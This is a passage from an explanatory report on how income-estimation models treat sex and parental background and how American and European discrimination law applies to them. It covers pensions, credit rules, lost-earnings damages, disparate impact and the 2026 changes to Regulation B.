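All these corrections start from a model of recorded pay, and their loss of accuracy is also measured against recorded pay. If those records reflect discrimination, ranking the models by accuracy can put them in the wrong order. Suppose the whole 0.10 penalty in the running example is underpayment, so that women should earn what men in the same job earn.

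| Model | Error against recorded pay | Error against equal pay for the same job |
|---|---|---|
| Sex as an input | 0 | 0.0050 |
| Sex dropped | 0.0021 | 0.0029 |
| Sex averaged out | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Men's estimate for everyone | 0.0050 | 0 |
| Demographic parity | 0.0105 | 0.0065 |

The model that looked perfect is now worse than every other except demographic parity, and using men's estimates for everyone makes no errors. But the developer can't tell from the payroll which column to use. The first column would be right if the 0.10 came from unrecorded experience.

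Averaging out sex doesn't undo underpayment either. It spreads the penalty over everyone, so a woman outside care work gets an estimate of $19.11 instead of the $20.09 that a man earns. Lindholm and colleagues say that their formula doesn't try to correct historical or current injustice. The formula would work the same way if the labels "woman" and "man" were swapped.

The 0.20 deduction for care work is harder to correct. If it reflects devaluation of work done by women, it affects every care worker in the data, so a model can't learn the proper rate from any of them. Demographic parity also can't identify the women whom employers kept out of better-paid jobs. In the example, it selects two thirds of the women in care work at random and raises their predictions to $17.29.

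Researchers call this problem label bias, meaning that the recorded outcome a model learns to predict differs systematically from the one that matters. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) discusses it in hiring and university admissions, where developers often train models on past human evaluations because no record of the candidates' true quality exists. Similarly, a salary accurately records what an employer paid but is only indirect evidence of what the work was worth.

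Lipton and colleagues suggest keeping estimation separate from decisions for this reason. An uncorrected estimate may reflect past prejudice, but everyone knows what it estimates, and whoever uses it can adjust the decision. A lender needs to know what a woman is actually paid, because she will repay the loan from her wages. The sex-averaged estimate of $19.11 is almost a dollar an hour too high for that purpose. An employer setting her salary needs to know what the job should pay, and if the penalty is underpayment, the same $19.11 is almost a dollar too low.

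## Laws that forbid sex as an input

A developer can build all four models compared in the payroll example, but employers, lenders and courts may not be allowed to act on all of them. The main obstacle is the ban on disparate treatment, called direct discrimination in European law, which means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute. Anyone who acts on estimates from a model with sex as an input risks breaching that ban. The obvious defence is that the estimates are right on average. American and European courts have addressed most of that argument in cases about life expectancy.

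### True averages in pensions and insurance

The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power paid retired women the same monthly pensions as men of the same age, seniority and salary. Women's pensions cost more in total because women live longer on average, so the Department deducted 14.84% more from women's pay than from men's. In City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart (1978), the US Supreme Court accepted that women live longer on average but held the deductions unlawful.

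Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate against "any individual" in pay because of sex. In City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart (1978), the Supreme Court applied the word "individual" literally to a pension plan that required larger contributions from women because women live longer on average. Many women die younger than the average man, and under the plan these women took home less throughout their careers and got no extra years of pension in return. The Court compared this to a job that requires height, where an employer can't turn away a tall woman because women are shorter on average. Its test was whether the employer treated a person in a way that would have been different but for that person's sex. Under that test, an employer can't justify such treatment by citing a group average, even an accurate one.

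The Department argued that equal deductions would make men subsidise women. The Court replied that insurance always makes low-risk people subsidise high-risk people, and that Title VII has no exception for practices that reflect an employer's costs. Chief Justice Burger dissented, partly because nobody can know when a particular employee will die, so a pension plan has to rely on groups. That is also the best argument for using sex to estimate income, especially for people with no earnings record. But it only justifies using an average, and an average for both sexes together would do. In Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris (1983), the Court applied the same rule to a plan that took equal contributions but paid women smaller monthly pensions.

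European insurers kept sex-based prices for longer. A 2004 EU directive required equal premiums and benefits for men and women, but it let member states exempt insurance where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. The Belgian consumer organisation Test-Achats challenged Belgium's exemption, and in 2011 the EU Court of Justice struck down the provision allowing such exemptions, with effect from 21 December 2012. The Court's reasoning was narrower than in Manhart. It held that the directive treated men's and women's situations as comparable for insurance, so an exemption with no end date contradicted the directive's aim. It did not rule out that accurate statistics could sometimes justify a difference. Advocate General Juliane Kokott, who advised the judges, had gone further, arguing that insurers were using sex as a convenient substitute for the habits and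 circumstances that really affect risk, and that EU law should not allow this any more than it would allow the same use of race.

The Court moved closer to her view in 2014, in a Finnish case known as X. Finland based lump-sum compensation for lasting work injuries on the life expectancy of people of the same age and sex as the injured worker. A man therefore got less than a woman of his age with the same injury. The Court ruled against this method, partly because a generalisation about men may be wrong for a particular man.

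### Setting pay

Using an income model to set salaries conflicts most directly with these rules. Under Manhart, it doesn't matter that a model with sex as an input accurately describes what men and women earn. If the employer pays a woman less because of her sex, it also shouldn't matter whether sex is entered in a data column or, as in the chatbot experiments, conveyed by a first name.

The Equal Pay Act of 1963 leads to the same result. It requires equal pay for men and women in the same establishment whose jobs demand equal skill, effort and responsibility under similar conditions. A worker doesn't have to prove that the employer meant to discriminate, but the employer can defend a pay difference by showing that it comes from seniority, merit, output or any other factor besides sex.

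A lower market rate for women isn't such a factor. Corning Glass paid women who inspected its products by day less than men who did the same work at night. The difference arose because men wouldn't accept the women's rate. In 1974 the Supreme Court found this understandable as economics but illegal under the Act. If the 0.10 penalty in the running example reflects unrecorded experience, the employer may pay for experience but has to measure it for each person, rather than assume that a woman has less of it because the other women in her job do.

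Both statutes protect men too, which limits the corrections an employer can use. If the employer in the running example paid people according to the demographic-parity estimates, two thirds of the women in care work would earn more than any man in the same job, and the men could sue. In Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services (2025), the Supreme Court confirmed that Title VII doesn't require stronger evidence from majority-group plaintiffs.

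EU law requires equal pay for equal work or work of equal value, and since a 1976 ruling workers have been able to rely directly on the treaty's equal pay rule in court. An employer can't excuse direct discrimination by showing that women earn less elsewhere. Because the rule covers work of equal value, a woman in care work can also compare her pay with that of men in a different job, which American law mostly doesn't allow. Employers may still use separate life tables for men and women when they fund some workplace pensions, an exception similar to the old insurance opt-out.

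### Estimating income for credit

In the United States, a card issuer's income model must comply with both Regulation Z and Regulation B. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1026.51 Ability to Pay* contains the relevant section of Regulation Z and its official commentary. Before opening an account or raising a limit, an issuer must consider whether the customer can afford the minimum payments. It may take the customer's income from the application, from third parties or from a statistically sound model that gives a reasonable estimate. It may also consider other factors, if it does so consistently with Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974.

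Regulation B forbids lenders to consider sex, marital status or certain other traits in any system for evaluating creditworthiness. This covers income estimates used in the credit decision. For a job of 2,000 hours a year, the model with sex as an input would estimate about $3,800 less for a woman outside care work than for a man. The lender can't use this model, even though both estimates are exactly right.

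Regulation B lets a statistically sound scoring system use an applicant's age, provided that it doesn't count old age against anyone. The regulation makes no such exception for sex, which suggests that the ban on using sex is deliberate. It also forbids lenders to use aggregate statistics on how likely a group is to have or raise children, or to assume that someone's income will fall for that reason. A lender therefore can't use data on mothers' earnings to lower its estimate of a young woman's future income, even if the data are excellent.

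The ban on marital status makes it harder to estimate income that an applicant shares with a partner. For applicants aged 21 or over, Regulation Z lets issuers count income to which the applicant can reasonably expect access, such as a partner's salary that regularly goes into a joint account. A model trained on people's own pay will underestimate this income for a stay-at-home parent. Marital status would help correct the error, but the issuer has to get the information from the application or account records instead.

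Regulation B bars lenders from discounting income because it comes from a part-time job, although they may consider its amount and whether it is likely to continue. If two applicants each earn $30,000, one of them part-time, the lender can't count the part-timer's income for less for that reason. An income model that uses weekly hours is harder to judge. If a part-timer's pay is unknown, a low estimate is plausibly just an estimate of the amount, which lenders may consider. Replacing a reported $30,000 with a lower figure because the job is part-time would look much more like the discounting that the rule forbids.

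Lenders could once use sex openly only in special credit programmes for groups that have trouble getting loans. An April 2026 rule bars them from using sex to define who qualifies for these programmes, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. The rule also changed the law on neutral inputs.

One of Europe's clearest decisions on sex in credit scoring favoured a man who tried to buy building materials online on credit in 2015. The lender, Svea Ekonomi, refused him because of a statistical score, although he had no record of missed payments. The score used his age, sex, mother tongue and place of residence. It gave men fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers, because men and Finnish speakers defaulted more often.

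In 2018, Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal found that a man who was refused credit would have got it if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. The lender had judged him by other people's payment records without looking at his own finances. The tribunal held that this was direct discrimination and ordered the lender to stop or face a €100,000 fine. A model that used sex to predict income would more often work against women, but the tribunal's objection would apply equally.

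### Lost earnings in court

American courts still allow experts to use sex openly when they estimate lost earnings. Betsey (2020), in *Compensating vs. Making One Whole*, describes the assumptions an economist needs for someone with little or no work history. They include the education the person would have reached, average pay at that level, the growth of pay and the number of years the person would have worked. The economist then converts the yearly amounts into one sum payable now. With annual pay w, growth g, discount rate r and T years of work, the sum is

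Σ w × (1 + g)ᵗ / (1 + r)ᵗ, for t = 1 to T.

Dividing by (1 + r)ᵗ allows for the interest that money paid today will earn. After a death, many courts also subtract what the person would have spent on themselves.

Separate tables for men and women can change almost every term in the calculation. In the running example, the average pay an expert would use for a child is $19.30 an hour for a boy, $16.12 for a girl and $17.64 if the tables combine the sexes. If growth and discounting cancel out, lost earnings over 40 years of 2,000 hours each are $1.54 million for the boy and $1.29 million for the girl. Tables that give women shorter working lives widen the difference.

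In a 2009 survey, forensic economists, who specialise in estimates for courts, considered the case of a two-year-old Black boy who would never be able to work. Betsey reports that 92% would have used data specific to his sex and 44% data specific to his race. Betsey knew of no later survey that repeated the question. Scanlon, in *It's Time to End the Use of Race & Gender Statistics*, describes a lawsuit over a 1996 car accident that killed a six-year-old girl and an unborn boy. The girl was doing exceptionally well at school and already had a college fund, but both sides estimated higher lost earnings for the boy.

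In United States v. Bedonie (2004), a judge was deciding how much two people convicted of manslaughter should pay for their victims' lost income. The judge asked for estimates with and without the adjustments, so the case shows their effect in dollars. Both victims were Native American, one a young man and the other a three-month-old girl, Beyoncé Serawop. According to *Race-Conscious Damages Calculations After SFFA*, a note in the Texas Law Review, the expert multiplied the man's expected earnings by 0.58 and the girl's by 0.77, the ratios of Native American to white earnings for each sex. For the man, with a high-school education, this lowered the estimate from $744,442 to $433,562.

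The estimate for the girl also assumed a woman's pay and a woman's shorter working life. The judge's second set of figures used the average pay of all Americans, and it used a man's working life because no working-life table for both sexes existed.

| Assumed education | Adjusted for sex and race | Unadjusted |
|---|---|---|
| No high-school diploma | $171,366 | $308,633 |
| High-school diploma | $251,148 | $511,623 |
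| Some college | $273,000 | $576,106 |

The adjusted figures are 47% to 56% of the unadjusted ones. Without the 0.77 for race, the reduction is still roughly 28% to 38%, so sex lowered the girl's estimate more than race did.

The judge used the unadjusted figures as a matter of fairness, without deciding whether the Constitution required it. He also refused to base the man's award on average incomes in a nearby county, because most people there were Native American and the county would have been a proxy for race. He awarded the girl's estate $325,751, which included payments she would have received from her tribe. An appeals court later reversed the man's award because the judge had lacked the power to reopen that case. It upheld the girl's award in *United States of America v. Redd Rock Serawop* (Henry, 2007), which treated the choice of tables as within the judge's discretion, so other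 judges remained free to use sex-based tables. The expert had testified that adjusting for sex was standard practice and that he knew of no economist who had ever left it out, whereas adjusting for race was not a standard technique for him.

### Whether the tables reflect reality

The prosecutors and the defendants in Bedonie both wanted the adjustments. The government argued that the data reflected economic reality, however regrettable, and that the victims' actual losses depended on that reality. The argument follows from the purpose of damages, which is to put people where they would have been without the injury. If a girl would have earned a woman's wage, an award based on a man's wage gives her more than she lost, at the defendant's expense.

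One reply is that the tables record the careers of women who started work decades ago, while a girl injured today will not start for many years. In Reilly v. United States (1987), an expert used a survey of women's work from 1978 to 1980 to cut the expected working life of a girl with brain damage by 40%. The judge doubted that the survey was a good guide to women's work in the twenty-first century and refused the reduction.

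Another reply is that if employers underpay women for equal work, a court that projects the same underpayment into a girl's future is assuming that her employers will break the law. In the running example, this argument would raise a girl's figure from $16.12 to $17.81, the average if women got men's pay in the jobs they now hold. It doesn't cover the remaining difference from a boy's $19.30, which comes from occupation. I find nothing in the forecast itself that justifies closing that gap, so a court would have to accept the broader principle in Manhart that a person's sex shouldn't determine what they get, even when the average for their sex is accurate.

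If the tables make harming a girl cost less than harming a boy, companies also have less reason to prevent injuries to girls. The sponsor of California's ban made the same argument about poor communities, where companies that cause harm would pay less in damages. Defenders of the tables can answer that damages are meant to compensate victims, and that fines and regulation deter harm better.

Abolishing sex-specific tables wouldn't help women in every case. Women live longer than men, so a single life table for both sexes would shorten the period for which an injured woman's award covers medical care.

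### Constitutional tests for race and sex

The US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection binds judges and juries when they set damages, but it restricts the use of race more than the use of sex. Under a test called strict scrutiny, a racial classification must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. *Race-Conscious Damages Calculations After SFFA* argues that race-based tables cannot pass this test after the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious university admissions. The Court rejected the use of race as a stand-in for other traits, even when it was well intentioned and race was only one factor among many. Making damages slightly more accurate is unlikely to count as a compelling interest, and broad categories such as "Asian" are too crude to be narrowly tailored. A court could still consider facts about the person, such as the quality of the local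 schools.

A classification by sex needs only a substantial relation to an important objective, though the government's justification must be "exceedingly persuasive". Accurate compensation is plausibly an important objective, and sex does predict earnings, so sex-based tables have a better chance of being upheld than race-based ones. But the Supreme Court has been sceptical of statistics in sex cases too. In Craig v. Boren (1976), Oklahoma defended a higher age limit for men buying weak beer with figures showing that police had arrested 2% of young men and 0.18% of young women for drunk driving. The Court found the link between sex and drunk driving too weak. Sex differences in pay involve a much larger share of people, so the case doesn't settle whether earnings tables can use sex.

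### State bans and pending bills

State rules on the tables vary widely. Colorado requires courts to admit certain race-based life tables, while New Jersey, according to Betsey, requires life tables that combine the sexes and races. Only some of the newer statutes deal with earnings, and they differ in whether they cover sex.

Oregon's *HB 4008* (2018) makes projections of future earnings inadmissible if they take race or ethnicity into account, and it requires judges to tell juries not to consider either. It doesn't cover sex, so it leaves experts free to use separate tables for men and women. Newell, a lawyer who summarised the bill for legislators, described it as the first such statute in the country. It took effect in 2019.

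The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 41* (2019) covers gender as well as race and ethnicity. Since 2020, estimates of lost earnings after an injury or wrongful death "shall not be reduced" on any of these grounds. The law doesn't specify which earnings table to use instead. In the running example, an expert who used $17.64 for every child would raise the girl's figure but lower the boy's from $19.30, and the boy's lawyer might call that a reduction based on gender. Using $19.30 for everyone would avoid the dispute but overstate average earnings. *How Has Civil Code 3361 Impacted Economic Damages*, from the consulting firm J.S. Held, also describes the wording as difficult for experts to apply.

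The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S3888* (2025) would forbid reductions in damages because of sex, race, marital status and many other traits, and any reduction based on statistical tables alone. The list includes age, so the bill, read literally, would stop a court from awarding a 60-year-old less than a 30-year-old for the shorter career ahead. The bill reached a third reading in May 2025, but FastDemocracy's *S 3888* (2025) shows it back in the Judiciary Committee on 7 January 2026, with no later action. BillTrack50 (2025) lists the Assembly version as in committee from the same day. Both bills will lapse at the end of 2026 unless they pass.

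The *Fair Calculations in Civil Damages Act of 2025*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would stop federal courts from awarding damages based on earnings projections that take race, ethnicity or sex into account. Unlike California's law, it would apply whether using those attributes lowered or raised the award. State courts, which hear most injury cases, would get only guidance. Neither the House nor the Senate version had left committee by June 2026, and both lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

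### Sex used only in training

These rules clearly cover a model that needs a person's sex to make an estimate. It is less clear whether they cover sex-averaged predictions, which use sex only in training. No American court appears to have decided whether using sex this way is disparate treatment.

The Manhart test favours the developer because a woman's sex-averaged estimate would be the same if she were recorded as a man. Averaging changes the estimate for each occupation, but by the same amount for women and men. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argued in 2020 that using race in an algorithm to decide how other traits should count is not necessarily disparate treatment. *Race-Aware Algorithms* likewise argues that the law permits many ways of taking race into account when designing a model.

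The opposing argument is that the purpose of a correction can make it unlawful. In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), the city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because too few Black candidates had scored well enough. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, even though the city had discarded everyone's results. A developer who retrains a model because it selects too few women could face the same objection. Jason Bent, another legal scholar, analysed such corrections as a form of affirmative action and concluded in 2020 that the law left room for them, but the 2023 admissions decision has since narrowed that room for corrections based on race. Ricci also allows employers to consider how to make a test fair before they use it, which helps the developer.

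Sex-averaging should be easier to defend than training for demographic parity because it stops occupation from standing in for sex without setting a target for women's estimates. Under a parity target, a man who is denied a job or a loan could argue that the developer chose the model because it would disadvantage men. Separate thresholds for men and women are riskier still, because a 1991 amendment to Title VII explicitly forbids employers to adjust scores or use different cut-offs by sex in tests for hiring and promotion.

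Lenders have less room than employers, because Regulation B's ban on taking sex into account "in any system" of evaluation could extend to training a model. European insurers have clearer guidance. The European Commission says in its guidelines on the Test-Achats ruling that insurers may still use sex in calculations for their customers as a whole, as long as this doesn't lead to different premiums or benefits for individual men and women. That appears to permit the averaging method Lindholm and colleagues propose for insurance prices, although the guidelines don't bind the courts.

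## Laws on neutral inputs with unequal effects

An employer or lender that leaves sex out of its income model usually complies with the ban on disparate treatment. The model may still give women lower estimates, as the occupation-only model in the running example does, and disparate-impact law can apply to it. Under that law, a practice is unlawful if it has unequal effects that its user can't justify, even if it never mentions a protected attribute.

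The US Supreme Court introduced the idea in Griggs v. Duke Power Co. (1971). Duke Power required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black applicants than white ones, and the company had never shown that they measured the ability to do the work. The Court held that Title VII forbade them regardless of the company's intent.

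### How a claim proceeds

The claimant first shows that a particular practice causes unequal effects. Suppose a lender approves anyone with estimated pay of at least $15.50 an hour. The occupation-only model estimates $15.26 for care workers and $19.43 for everyone else, so the lender approves 80% of men and 40% of women. The women's rate is half the men's. Under a rule of thumb in federal employment guidelines, a pass rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate is evidence of adverse impact. Occupation is the obvious cause here because it is the model's only feature, but when a model uses hundreds of features, the cause may be impossible to isolate. Title VII then lets a worker challenge the whole decision process as one practice.

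The defendant must then justify the practice. Under Title VII, an employer has to show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Until 2026, the equivalent test for lenders was a legitimate business need. The official commentary on Regulation B, the rules for the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, gave the example of a minimum income for an overdraft, which might exclude more women than men but would probably be lawful if income at that level was demonstrably related to creditworthiness.

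Even a justified practice can be unlawful if an alternative would serve the same need with less unequal effects. The sex-averaged model, which estimates $15.64 for care workers and $19.11 for the others, is an obvious candidate.

| Method, with a $15.50 cut-off | Men approved | Women approved | Wrongly refused | Wrongly approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation only | 80% | 40% | 20 men | None |
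| Sex-averaged | 100% | 100% | None | 60 women |
| Checking actual pay | 100% | 40% | None | None |

The sex-averaged model removes the disparity, but it approves 60 women who earn $14.88, which is 62 cents less than the lender wants. Whether it meets the lender's need equally well depends on how much those 62 cents affect repayment. Checking payslips is error-free but produces the largest disparity of the three methods. A claimant who wants a less discriminatory alternative therefore can't assume that a more accurate method will reduce the disparity.

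A lender estimating annual income can easily justify using part-time work as a feature, because hours directly determine annual income, but an employer would find it harder to justify using past part-time work to set an hourly rate. Career breaks raise the same problem. If a year of experience adds 0.02 to log pay, a two-year break might justify a deduction of 0.04. A model might instead deduct 0.10 for any break, perhaps because most people with breaks are mothers and employers have paid mothers less. That is much more than two years of lost experience would justify. Counting each person's years of relevant work would be a less discriminatory alternative, and probably a better measure of what the employer wants to know.

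### Previous salary

Previous salary is the clearest example of a neutral feature that preserves an old pay gap. Suppose a new employer pays everyone 5% more than their last job did. The woman outside care work who earned $18.17 gets $19.08, and the man who earned $20.09 gets $21.09. The gap remains 0.10, although the new employer never considered anyone's sex. In the running example, each of the four pay levels belongs to one sex only, so a model that uses previous pay would reproduce the full raw gap of 0.18 without a sex column, compared with 0.097 for the occupation-only model.

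Fresno County in California used a formula of this kind. It added 5% to a new employee's last salary and placed the employee on the matching step of its pay scale. Aileen Rizo, a mathematics consultant, started on the lowest step and later learned that a man hired for the same job had started on the ninth. She sued under the Equal Pay Act, which doesn't require the three steps of a disparate-impact claim. The county argued that previous pay was a factor other than sex.

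In Rizo v. Yovino (2020), the federal appeals court for the western states held that previous pay is not a "factor other than sex", alone or combined with other factors, because it isn't related to the job and may reflect earlier discrimination. The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, does accept previous pay as such a factor. The Tenth and Eleventh Circuits accept it only alongside other factors, such as experience. The Supreme Court declined to hear Fresno County's appeal in Rizo, so the rule still depends on where the worker lives.

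Many legislatures have banned employers from asking applicants about their pay history instead of leaving the issue to the courts. Massachusetts passed the first statewide ban in 2016, and more than 20 states now have some form of ban. Philadelphia's chamber of commerce argued that the city's ban violated employers' freedom of speech, but an appeals court upheld it in 2020. The EU's 2023 directive on pay transparency also forbids employers to ask about pay history, and member states had until June 2026 to put it into national law.

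Early evidence suggests that salary history bans have not increased statistical discrimination, although in theory they could, because they remove real information about applicants. The economist James Bessen and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the bans raised the pay of people who changed jobs by about 5% overall and 8% for women.

### The effects test in American credit law

The Federal Reserve Board added an "effects test" to Regulation B in 1977, and the test remained when the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took over the regulation in 2011. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" and told agencies to give its enforcement low priority. The Bureau proposed deleting the effects test that November. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed,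 and adopted the proposal unchanged in a final rule published on 22 April 2026, which took effect on 21 July.

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) bases the rule mainly on the wording of the Act. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, largely because it forbids lenders and landlords to "otherwise make unavailable" a home, a phrase about results. Title VII similarly forbids practices that "otherwise adversely affect" an employee. The credit act only makes it unlawful to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of sex and other attributes. The Board had relied instead on committee reports from 1976, according to which courts could consider the effects of a lender's practices, but the Bureau replies that committee reports aren't law.

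The Bureau also argues that the effects test works against the Act's purpose. A lender that fears liability must consider how each policy affects women and men, or Black and white applicants, and may then adjust the policy to balance the results. The Bureau believes this encourages the use of protected attributes, which the Act forbids, and raises constitutional problems.

Opponents read the same words differently. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened the first lawsuit against the rule on 27 May, points out that the Court in Griggs described disparate impact as discrimination "on the basis of" race. Congress wrote the credit act three years later, with Griggs in mind, and in 1995 and 1997 rejected bills that would have limited the act to intentional discrimination. The complaint also warns that models can "bake in" past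 discrimination, which is hard to challenge if a claimant must prove intent. Two of the plaintiffs are companies that test lenders' models for discrimination, and they say they have already lost work because of the rule.

The CFPB answers that the Court in Griggs used "on the basis of" and "because of" interchangeably, so neither phrase settles whether a law covers disparate impact. The CFPB's argument is weakest on another section of the Fair Housing Act, which deals with home loans. That section bans discrimination in terms much like those of the credit act and has no phrase about results, yet the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it covers disparate impact. The CFPB explains this by a nearby exemption for property appraisers, which would be pointless if the section covered only intentional discrimination. The credit act's exemptions, by contrast, excuse the open use of attributes such as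 age. The distinction is reasonable, but the Court explained its reading of the home-loan section so little that either side can cite it. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the credit act covers disparate impact.

Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the plaintiffs in the May case didn't ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case is pending, and that written arguments run until 12 January 2027. A second lawsuit followed on 29 October. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, names the plaintiffs as the National Urban League (a civil rights group) and an association of Massachusetts community development corporations. They sued in federal court in Massachusetts and challenge the same three parts of the rule as the earlier case, including the removal of the effects test.

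The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also enforces the credit act against some lenders, adopted the Bureau's position in August 2026. *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* commits the agency to bring no more disparate-impact claims of any kind. The FTC had brought such claims against car dealers whose Black and Latino customers paid more on average. It now argues that almost every policy affects some groups differently, so an agency that can bring these claims can choose its targets at will. It also cites the four-fifths rule as an example of a suspect statistical method.

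### Proxies chosen on purpose

The new Regulation B still prohibits lenders from using neutral features as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people because of a protected attribute. For example, a lender would break the law if it removed sex from its income model and then added first names in order to lower women's estimates.

The occupation-only model probably would not count as intentional discrimination, because its excessive deduction for care work arose in training and nobody designed it. Keeping the model after an audit revealed the deduction may not be enough to prove intent either. In Personnel Administrator v. Feeney (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a Massachusetts hiring preference for veterans, although more than 98% of them were men. The state had foreseen the effect on women, but the Court required proof that it acted because of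 that effect, not merely in spite of it. Feeney was a constitutional case, but the FTC cites it as a guide to finding hidden intent behind neutral policies.

The word "advantaging" matters to developers who want to correct a model. If a lender searches for features that raise women's approval rate, a rejected man could argue that the lender designed those features as proxies to favour women. Here too, the sex-averaged model would be easier to defend than one trained to reach demographic parity.

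### Federal and state law that remains

Disparate impact remains part of American employment law because Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991, but the executive branch has stopped using it. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has ended its own disparate-impact investigations. In June 2026, the DOJ Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* declared the Commission's guidelines unconstitutional, reasoning that they allow liability for effects alone and so push employers to consider race. Government lawyers must follow that opinion, but courts don't have to. Zheliabovskii (2026), in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, notes that workers can still sue.

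The Fair Housing Act also still applies to mortgages. If a bank used the same occupation-based income estimates for mortgages and credit cards, a woman refused a mortgage could bring a federal disparate-impact claim, but a woman refused a card would first have to persuade a court that the Bureau has misread the credit act.

State law fills part of the gap. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle claims, including one over its use of a neutral input, the average loan default rate at an applicant's college. The state's attorney general said this input disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules in December 2025. Since January 2026 Illinois has barred employers from using artificial intelligence that has a discriminatory effect in decisions such as hiring and promotion, and from using ZIP codes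 as a proxy for a protected attribute.

Colorado passed a law on artificial intelligence in 2024 that went further, but replaced it before it took effect. The 2024 law would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", including unlawful unequal effects, in lending, employment and other important decisions. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower law that starts on 1 January 2027. The new law drops the duty of care and mainly requires companies to tell people about automated decisions, explain unfavourable ones and offer human review. Colorado's ordinary discrimination laws still apply to decisions made with a model.

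### Indirect discrimination in Europe

European law applies a similar test but puts more of the burden of proof on the defendant. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral criterion puts one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless the criterion is an appropriate and necessary means of achieving a legitimate aim. The test in Britain's Equality Act 2010 is nearly the same, but its wording is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". In employment cases, an American worker has to prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists, while a European employer has to show that the criterion was necessary, which includes explaining why a less discriminatory one wouldn't work.

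The test developed from cases about part-time work. The German department store Bilka gave part-time staff a company pension only if they had worked full time for at least 15 years, and most of its part-timers were women. The EU Court of Justice ruled in 1986 that the store had to show a real business need for the rule. In Nimz (1991), the City of Hamburg counted part-timers' years of service at half the rate for promotion to a higher pay grade, arguing that full-time staff gain experience faster. The Court called this a generalisation and said the city had to show how experience related to the particular work and how much the extra hours added to that experience. An employer whose model deducts a fixed amount for part-time years would have to show the same.

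A complex pay model can make a discrimination case harder for the employer rather than the worker. In Danfoss (1989), employees of a Danish company couldn't tell how it had calculated their pay supplements. The European Court of Justice held that if women earn less on average under an opaque pay system, the employer must prove that the system doesn't discriminate. In Essop v Home Office (2017), Black and minority ethnic civil servants had failed a promotion test more often than white ones, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court ruled that claimants needn't explain why a criterion disadvantages their group.

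American and EU law differ most on occupation. In the early 1980s the State of Washington set salaries by market rates, which left mostly female jobs paying about 20% less than mostly male jobs that the state's own study had rated as equally demanding. A federal appeals court ruled in 1985 that following the market was too broad a policy to challenge as disparate impact. In Enderby (1993), the EU Court ruled that a British health authority had to justify paying speech therapists, nearly all of them women, less than pharmacists if the jobs were of equal value. A shortage of pharmacists could justify only as much of the difference as it explained. If care work in the running example were of equal value to the other work, a European employer would have to justify the 0.20 deduction in the same way, and showing that the model had learned it from market pay would not be enough.

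EU and British law on indirect sex discrimination also covers credit, so a card issuer there must be ready to justify estimating income from occupation. Most American issuers no longer have to defend such estimates under federal law.

### Parental background

Most discrimination laws don't cover parents' class. No American federal statute lists it, and neither does the Equality Act. The English graduates from poor homes who earn 5% less than colleagues with the same degree and employer therefore have no claim on that ground. An employer in London could even use parents' occupations in its pay model. It would risk an indirect discrimination claim only if the effects fell unequally on a group that the Act protects, such as an ethnic minority. Public bodies in Scotland and Wales must consider socio-economic disadvantage in their major decisions, but this duty gives individuals no right to compensation.

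Other places do list social origin or a similar attribute. Australia's Fair Work Act bars employers from acting against workers because of their social origin, South Africa's employment law has a similar ban, and Quebec protects "social condition". Since 2016 France has banned discrimination based on visible economic vulnerability, which concerns a person's present poverty more than their parents' class. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights includes social origin, but its directives on employment discrimination don't, so the Charter's protection has had little effect on private employers.

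An EU consumer credit directive that applies from 20 November 2026 forbids lenders to discriminate on any ground listed in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as social origin, when they set conditions for a loan. Lenders may still offer different terms for objective reasons. A lender that used parents' occupations to estimate a young applicant's future income would now have to justify doing so. No court has yet decided how far the ban covers features that only correlate with social origin, such as the applicant's school or neighbourhood.

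### Whether accuracy is enough

A company will usually defend its model by showing that the disputed feature improves predictions. The DOJ Office of Legal Counsel would accept almost any such showing under Title VII, because it reads the law as requiring only that a practice rationally serve a valid business purpose. But the Supreme Court similarly loosened the employer's burden in 1989, and Congress passed the 1991 amendment largely to reverse that decision. Parsons Behle & Latimer's *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* (2026) illustrates the traditional rule with a requirement that employees be able to lift 100 pounds, which excludes more women than men and is lawful only if the business needs it. Under that rule, a firm that predicted perfectly who can lift 100 pounds could still lose its case if the job never involved lifting that much.

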